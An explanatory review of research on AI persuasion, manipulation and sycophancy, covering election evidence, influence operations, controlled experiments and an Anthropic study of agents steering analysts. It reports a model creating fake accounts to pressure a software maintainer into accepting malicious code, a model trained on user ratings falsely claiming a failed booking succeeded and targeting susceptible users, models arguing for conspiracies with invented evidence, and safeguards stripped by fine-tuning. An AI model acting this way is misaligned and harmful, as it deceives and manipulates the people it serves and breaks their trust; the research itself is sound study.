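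Besides adding a paragraph to a chatbot's instructions, a determined company could train the model to persuade, slant the sources it cites, or tilt its answers on hundreds of subjects at once. The experiment did not test these other methods. Velez and colleagues note that even a shift this small could matter in a close election, particularly if it reached most of a popular chatbot's users.

### Looking for persuasion in elections

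If AI were changing many minds, we should see signs of it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for them in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This comparison rules out little. Polls miss for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The result also reveals little about conversations, because AI was used here to make advertisements.

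The campaign chatbots that Tadepalli describes are more relevant. A few campaigns used them to canvass voters by text message, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the same response rate, so about 17,000 people reply. If the chatbot shifted the votes of 21 in every 100 of them, as the open conversation did for basic income, the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, or 0.36% of the people it texted. That assumption is generous, since voters hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. Such a gain could decide a very close race, but no poll would detect it. The absence of a visible swing is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but little evidence against a modest one.

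Opportunities to persuade also arise when voters start a conversation with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who start such conversations are probably the most politically engaged, whose minds are the hardest to change.

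Cost estimates suggest that AI gives campaigns an advantage without transforming them. Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is fairly modest because both figures include the cost of reaching people.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar view to Tadepalli's, but more hesitantly. Linch guesses that current AI falls somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include holding attention, building relationships and shaping public opinion on a large scale. This is lower than experiments in which models beat champion debaters would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI appears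 to have outside them.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating two different questions as one. The experiments measure how persuasive a model is after a conversation has started. Linch and Tadepalli ask how much influence models have overall, which also depends on whether anyone listens.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Linch takes a University of Zurich study especially seriously as evidence for strong persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to anyone whose reply changes their view.

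*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their findings, describes how the system worked:

1. It assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as a model had guessed them from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.
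2. Models drafted 16 candidate replies.
3. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher reviewed the winner, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by ordinary users. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. Their small advantage over the generic replies fits the UK finding that tailoring adds little.

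These numbers are impressive, but they allow only a rough comparison with people, because the researchers randomised the kind of AI reply and not whether a person or an AI replied. Each AI reply was also chosen from 16 candidates, whereas ordinary users often write their comments quickly. The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate would be too high. A delta is also a public acknowledgement made at the time, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

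Another advantage was that the models' comments included lies about who was writing. Linch lists comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Invented experience may persuade people in ways that honest argument cannot, so the results do not measure skill at reasoning alone. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will not follow ethical rules either. That seems right about the methods, but the setting is less typical, since users of this forum have asked strangers to argue with them. Although the experiment removed the payment and the consent form, it did not test whether the models could get people's attention in the first place.

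The project caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The main criticism, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), was that users had not given informed consent. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given it. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

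The university told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that its ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that this advice was not binding. The university stood by its approval, gave the lead researcher a warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, so the summary will probably remain the main record of the findings. Other academics will find it hard to repeat the experiment, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the kind of persuasion that worries people most.

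### Influence operations

Propagandists use language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of abuse, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. Models sometimes refuse such work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

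There is much less evidence that these operations have an effect. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads beyond where it started. None of the five operations in the company's first report, from 2024, scored above 2. Tadepalli points out that some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI placed a more recent group of accounts, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs", in the lowest category.

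In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation that it rated Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators appear to have run a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which worked across Latin America and tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. This case weakens Tadepalli's judgement, based on the 2024 ratings, that such operations are "hilariously" ineffective.

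However, AI persuasion does not seem to explain the operation's reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaign, though they did use it to produce fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names, but this also depended on editors accepting them.

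OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cases. AI-generated content did not appear to be the decisive factor in how much engagement an operation got, and the popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more. AI may help propagandists by reducing the work involved in paperwork, translation and drafting, which could let them run more operations at once without making any single message more convincing.

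Even a high score on the Breakout Scale is evidence only of reach, since a false story may appear in a national newspaper and convince few of its readers. Operators' own accounts of their success are also unreliable, because people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI can see how its customers use its models, but not what readers came to think. It also cannot see operators who run an open model on their own computers, so its reports probably miss some activity.

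### Social pressure from a model pursuing its own task

In all of these cases, a person or company wanted to influence someone, but in July 2026 a model used social pressure to complete its task without being asked to influence anyone. AISI (2026) was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. The model then created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project into accepting the code.

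The messages resembled an ordinary workplace dispute. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model writing to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Fake accounts can be effective because several people who seem to agree are harder to resist than one.

The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone outside the test. The incident is therefore evidence that the model is inclined to try such attacks, not that they work. It is also a single case, from a test of hacking skills that gave the model a goal that rewarded getting past obstacles. In its incident report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. But ignorance may not explain the attempt, because the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI replayed the scenario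 and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

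## When do models manipulate people, and does it work?

Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer without success. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the attempts at manipulation and their success for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view of a policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

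- reading information cards that favoured one option;
- talking with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but also had instructions not to deceive people or make things up;
- talking with the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, exaggerated appeals to fear, blaming or belittling an outside group, sowing doubt about a person's sources of information, sowing doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

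The researchers counted a belief as changed if someone who started out against the promoted option switched sides, or if anyone else moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Participants also decided whether to use what they believed was bonus money to donate to a campaign group, back their chosen funds or pay for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

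The cards were also one-sided, so the studies measure how much a conversation adds beyond one-sided written material. They don't compare manipulation with honest advice.

### The finance task

In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a steady fund and a risky one. For example, someone who first put $700 in the risky fund, then put $600 in the steady fund after talking to a model that promoted it, counted as switching funds. The table covers participants who first put more money in the fund the model didn't promote.

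| Condition | Switched | Did not switch | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 153 | 282 | 35% |
| Model with a hidden goal | 314 | 190 | 62% |
| Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate | 327 | 175 | 65% |

Among people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate them, 327 switched and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.869. Among card readers, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.543. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44, although the share who switched was not quite twice as large in the first group.

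The effect on money was smaller. About 52% of card readers staked some of their bonus on their chosen allocation, compared with 60% of people who talked to a model given only a hidden goal and 62% of those who talked to a model instructed to manipulate them. The chosen allocation could be one the model had argued against, so the stake measures people's confidence in their decision more than their obedience to the model.

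Some of the effect may also come from learning. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation let people engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did.

### Policy and health

The table gives odds ratios for all three subjects, always relative to the cards. An asterisk marks results that could easily be chance.

| Subject | Outcome | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
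|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Switched sides | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance | Strengthened existing view | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance | Staked bonus money | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Public policy | Switched sides | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Public policy | Strengthened existing view | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Public policy | Donated bonus money | 1.25* | 1.25* |
| Health | Switched sides | 0.79* | 1.42 |
| Health | Strengthened existing view | 0.73 | 1.04* |
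| Health | Paid for a trial | 1.02* | 1.16* |

In the health task, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, describes the model as least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They took the form of reviews by ordinary users, and 46% of the people who read them switched sides, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in policy. Health was not the model's weakest subject by the raw share of people who switched. When instructed to manipulate, the model switched 55% of people in the health task and about 49% in the policy task.

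Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other tasks. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

Outcomes also differed between countries, mainly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health tasks, although their existing views strengthened less. These comparisons combine people who read cards with people who talked to the model, so they don't establish that the model had more influence in one country than in another.

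### Do manipulative tactics help?

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy studies, where they had checked that another language model could identify them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on an outside group and appeals to guilt. But the instructions did not make the model detectably better at changing people's views on policy.

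The table allows six comparisons of belief change between the two versions of the model. The instructions to manipulate made a statistically significant difference in three of them (both health measures, and strengthened views in finance), so the results don't show that manipulation adds nothing. Nobody counted cues in the health and finance tasks, so the gain could have come from the cues or from something else that the instructions changed.

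Results varied by cue. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and actions, while attacks on an outside group and casting doubt on people's sources were associated with more belief change. Appeals to guilt might alienate people, or the model might have used them when it was already failing to persuade. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not correct for the number of relationships it tested, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

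The counts are also uncertain because they depend partly on who decides what is manipulative. The judging model was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on difficult cases. On those cases, experts agreed only weakly with the judging model and not at all with the ordinary raters.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the value of tactics more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

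Each participant talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help them. Another had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Chatbot | Shifted to a harmful purchase | Shifted to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% | 13% |
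| Hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 60% | 42% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 36% for the neutral chatbot, but the gap is large either way. The list of strategies did not increase the number of harmful choices. It may have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice, since 29% of people who discussed purchases with it mentioned signs of one, compared with 13% for the chatbot with only a hidden goal.

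However, the participants in this experiment didn't spend money or face the consequences of their choices. The products had no brands, and participants were rating options for an imaginary person's needs. The chatbots also knew each participant's personality traits. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to manipulate. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden goal can be enough to steer people, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen to real customers.

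### A worse fund, for real money

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided some of these problems by paying participants according to their investments. Participants chose between two providers of the same index fund, one with a low fee for each purchase and the other with a low fee at the end. Once a participant had decided how much to invest, one provider was better however the market moved, but working out which took some arithmetic. The researchers could therefore call a choice a mistake without knowing the participant's attitude to risk.

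Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot had only the facts about the fees and an instruction about which provider to recommend, with no list of tactics. When the researchers neutrally asked the same model which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of test cases.

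Human advisers with a financial incentive had less influence than the chatbot. The share choosing the better provider was 80% when the advisers promoted it and 49% when they promoted the worse one. People who worked as financial advisers had more influence than the other human advisers, but still less than the chatbot.

The losses were small. Under the fee schedule, someone who invested the maximum and chose the worse provider would end up with about 2% less in the fund. The experiment therefore resembles the everyday sale of slightly overpriced financial products more than it resembles fraud, where the victim may lose everything and has more reason to be suspicious.

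The dual-use problem is unusually clear here because the chatbot used the same ability to correct people's mistakes and to cause them, and only one line of its instructions differed.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* tests whether the same symmetry holds for beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. An AI search tool used for fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

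In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The gap between the two effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the safeguards made almost no difference, as the ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the modified version in both directions and followed the instruction to promote the theory 97% of the time.

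The truth may still have had some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to move. Political views made no clear difference.

Both versions of GPT-4o had explicit permission to invent evidence. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instead told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points.

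The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

Some of the harmful effect remained because true statements can also mislead. A chatbot can recount a real government cover-up from the 1960s, leave out the evidence against the theory under discussion, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each claim separately would miss much of this effect.

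The fourth experiment compared newer models that had their normal safeguards in place and were again allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
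| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward. The other three models followed their instructions and had larger effects than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect, though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. These models differ in many other ways, but the comparison again suggests that counting false claims is a poor way to predict how far people will be misled.

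Participants' willingness to speak publicly changed much less evenly. They wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model made them. People may be more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim under their own name than about believing it. However, participants didn't actually post anything, so these results only show what they said they would do.

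### Which causes a model will argue for

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into terrorism, but they can test whether a model would try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its 600 topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, and include 100 statements in favour of acts such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking. The tested model talks with a simulated person, played by GPT-4o, and another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt at persuasion. These judgements matched those of human raters 84% of the time.

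The 2025 results showed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 extreme statements but refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its developer had apparently trained it to recognise requests for a plan more reliably than requests to persuade someone else.

Companies can close this gap. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts after FAR.AI shared its results with the companies. But not every later model kept this improvement. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme statements, while Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them, up from about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

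Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash made fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, and the rate had risen and fallen across successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no clear trend. A test result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. The newest models in either set of tests were in the conspiracy experiment, and developers have since replaced them.

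A model that refuses to argue for violence may still mislead people. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme statements, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. The companies may consider conspiracy theories legitimate subjects for debate practice or fiction, but in the conspiracy experiment, the researchers told the models that they were talking to a person who was unsure what to believe, and allowed them to invent evidence.

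These tests measure only propensity, and under artificial conditions. Models may also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, when instructed to manipulate, used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people.

### Corrections, disclosure and warning labels

Safeguards can also act on the listener. At the end of the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have lied, and then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the second.

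This is good evidence that a false belief formed in a single conversation need not be permanent. But the correction came within minutes, and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled by a commercial chatbot may not find out for months, if at all.

Telling people about a conflict of interest did much less. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on which provider they chose. This made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence in either direction. The investors had reason to be suspicious, but they couldn't tell which advice to discount because they didn't know which provider would earn the bank its bonus.

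More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface labelled manipulative messages as they arrived, explained the tactic and named the incentive it might serve. These people moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who saw no labels.

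The result is promising, but every participant in that experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so it cannot show whether people with the labels would still trust an honest one. A tool that made people reject all advice would pass the same test. The researchers had also written the hidden objective themselves, whereas a tool monitoring a commercial chatbot would have to infer the company's aims from the conversation. Bad actors who run their own chatbots would also have no reason to add the labels.

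### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The best-supported safeguard is a model that sticks to the truth and declines to mislead people even when instructed to. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate greatly reduced the harm it did without making it worse at correcting false beliefs, but whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can leave that one out. GPT-5.2 behaved much as GPT-4o did with the instruction, even without being given it. This suggests that a developer can build the safeguard into the model, so that the people who deploy it can't remove it just by changing the instructions.

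The protection does not stop a chatbot from recommending a slightly worse fund with accurate facts about its fees. It can also be removed by retraining. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, using a service that OpenAI offers to customers, and the model then argued for between 93% and 100% of the extreme statements, depending on the type of harm. People who run an open model on their own computers can retrain it without any company's permission. Over-caution also has a drawback, since about 2% of the theories that participants named appeared to be true.

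Counting manipulative cues can help a developer reduce process harm, which is damage to people's reasoning, whether or not the tactics work. But the count does not measure the harm a model does to people's beliefs or finances. The eight cues leave out invented evidence, selective use of the truth and appeals to authority, which had the largest and longest-lasting effect in a small study of 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026). A chatbot could therefore use none of the eight cues and still lead most of its users to the worse fund.

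Studies of outcomes need a great many participants to detect a change. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro found more manipulative behaviour than in earlier models but no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. A developer reassured by such a result may be missing an increase that the study was too small to detect. This matters for Google's safety framework, which now includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

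## How can a chatbot harm its own users' judgement and feelings?

In most of the experiments so far, someone told the model what to promote, but a chatbot can also influence its users without being given such an aim. Developers train models partly on what people approve of, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Companies whose income depends on how long people keep talking also stand to gain from a chatbot that users find hard to leave.

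### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Some of it may come from the text a model first learns from, but training on people's ratings can add to it. Suppose the company behind the savings chatbot puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply and trains the model on the results:

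1. Customers ask about their plans. Some want to know whether to move all their savings into the risky fund.
2. The chatbot's replies vary a little by chance, so some warn the customer and others praise the plan.
3. Praise gets more thumbs-up ratings than warnings do.
4. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.
5. The updated chatbot talks to new customers and collects new ratings, and the company repeats the process.

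People rate a chatbot's answer within seconds, but any harm it causes may come years later, so the harm never affects the training. The chatbot can therefore learn to flatter users even though nobody asks it to.

Developers have more often used ratings indirectly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common method is to train a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and to use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers now also train models on written principles and on examples that other models produce. These steps can weaken the effect of users' bias towards replies that agree with them, but a preference model trained on people's choices can learn the same bias.

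In an early public case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because several changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

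### Singling out the susceptible

Six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had described a laboratory version of this loop. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on approval from simulated users played by other models.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful habit.

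In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, and the model learned to treat them differently. If ordinary users approve only of sound advice and susceptible users only of harmful encouragement, a model that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that always encourages harm pleases 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone, so training rewards it for finding the susceptible minority.

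This makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original's. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from falsely claiming success to the subtler tactic of discouraging people from making the trip.

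The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so. The simulated users' background descriptions made the susceptible ones fairly easy to identify, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Real users also differ in what they reward, and some would give negative feedback on a false booking confirmation once they reached the airport and found they had no booking.

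### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes the case of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable.

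To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not simply take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to return to it.

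One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. The effect varied little with personality or attitudes to AI, which suggests it is not confined to unusually vulnerable people. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and did not follow up to see who apologised.

The comparison also does not show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without a chatbot and reached a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide a portfolio or how much money to give a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic,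 or went straight to the decision.

People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who had no chat, whereas flattery that entrenched people should have moved them further apart. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still supplied enough facts and opposing arguments to moderate users' views. It also slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite result.

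Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced this benefit but didn't leave people further apart than if they hadn't chatted at all. Participants who used AI at least weekly benefited more, perhaps because they had learned to discount the praise.

The two sets of results are compatible, because someone dividing a portfolio may want the right answer, while someone recounting a quarrel may want to hear that they behaved well, and the chatbot has only their side of the story. The results on what users want are also compatible if people like some validation but not too much. Cheng's participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards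 more sycophancy over time. Competition for users may therefore keep models sycophantic without making them increasingly so.

### Advice that experts don't notice following

A chatbot can displace people's judgement without flattering them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts about an hour of realistic work with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate whether a farm advice programme had raised productivity and recommend expanding or ending it.

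Along the way they made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and a hidden instruction told it to make the best honest case for that side. If the agent had no influence, the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time. They agreed in 86% of the decisions. (News reports sometimes give this as 86% of participants.)

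KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many of the analysts probably hadn't yet formed a view. But when an analyst already had a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference on that question made a matching recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, but this difference could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that steers the intermediate steps may therefore largely determine the conclusion.

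When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence, and nobody suspected the coin flip (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

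Calling this manipulation would be an exaggeration, because the agent told no lies, both options were reasonable, and accepting a good argument is not a failure of reasoning. The agent also seems to have made the work better. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median times were 90 and 65 minutes respectively.

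If ten teams sign the same recommendation, readers may mistake one model's habits for ten independent judgements. Models do have such habits. When the researchers gave the agent no instruction about which side to take, it chose the same set of options in 91% of runs.

The study has limits beyond its size. The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and people who knew the subject might have resisted the agent more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. It is unclear how much expertise protects people. Experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in this study, but Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that experts checked an agent's output more often. In that study of 20 professionals, people who delegated more finished more of a data-science task but were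 also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Expertise may help people catch mistakes but be less useful when both options are defensible and there is no mistake to catch.

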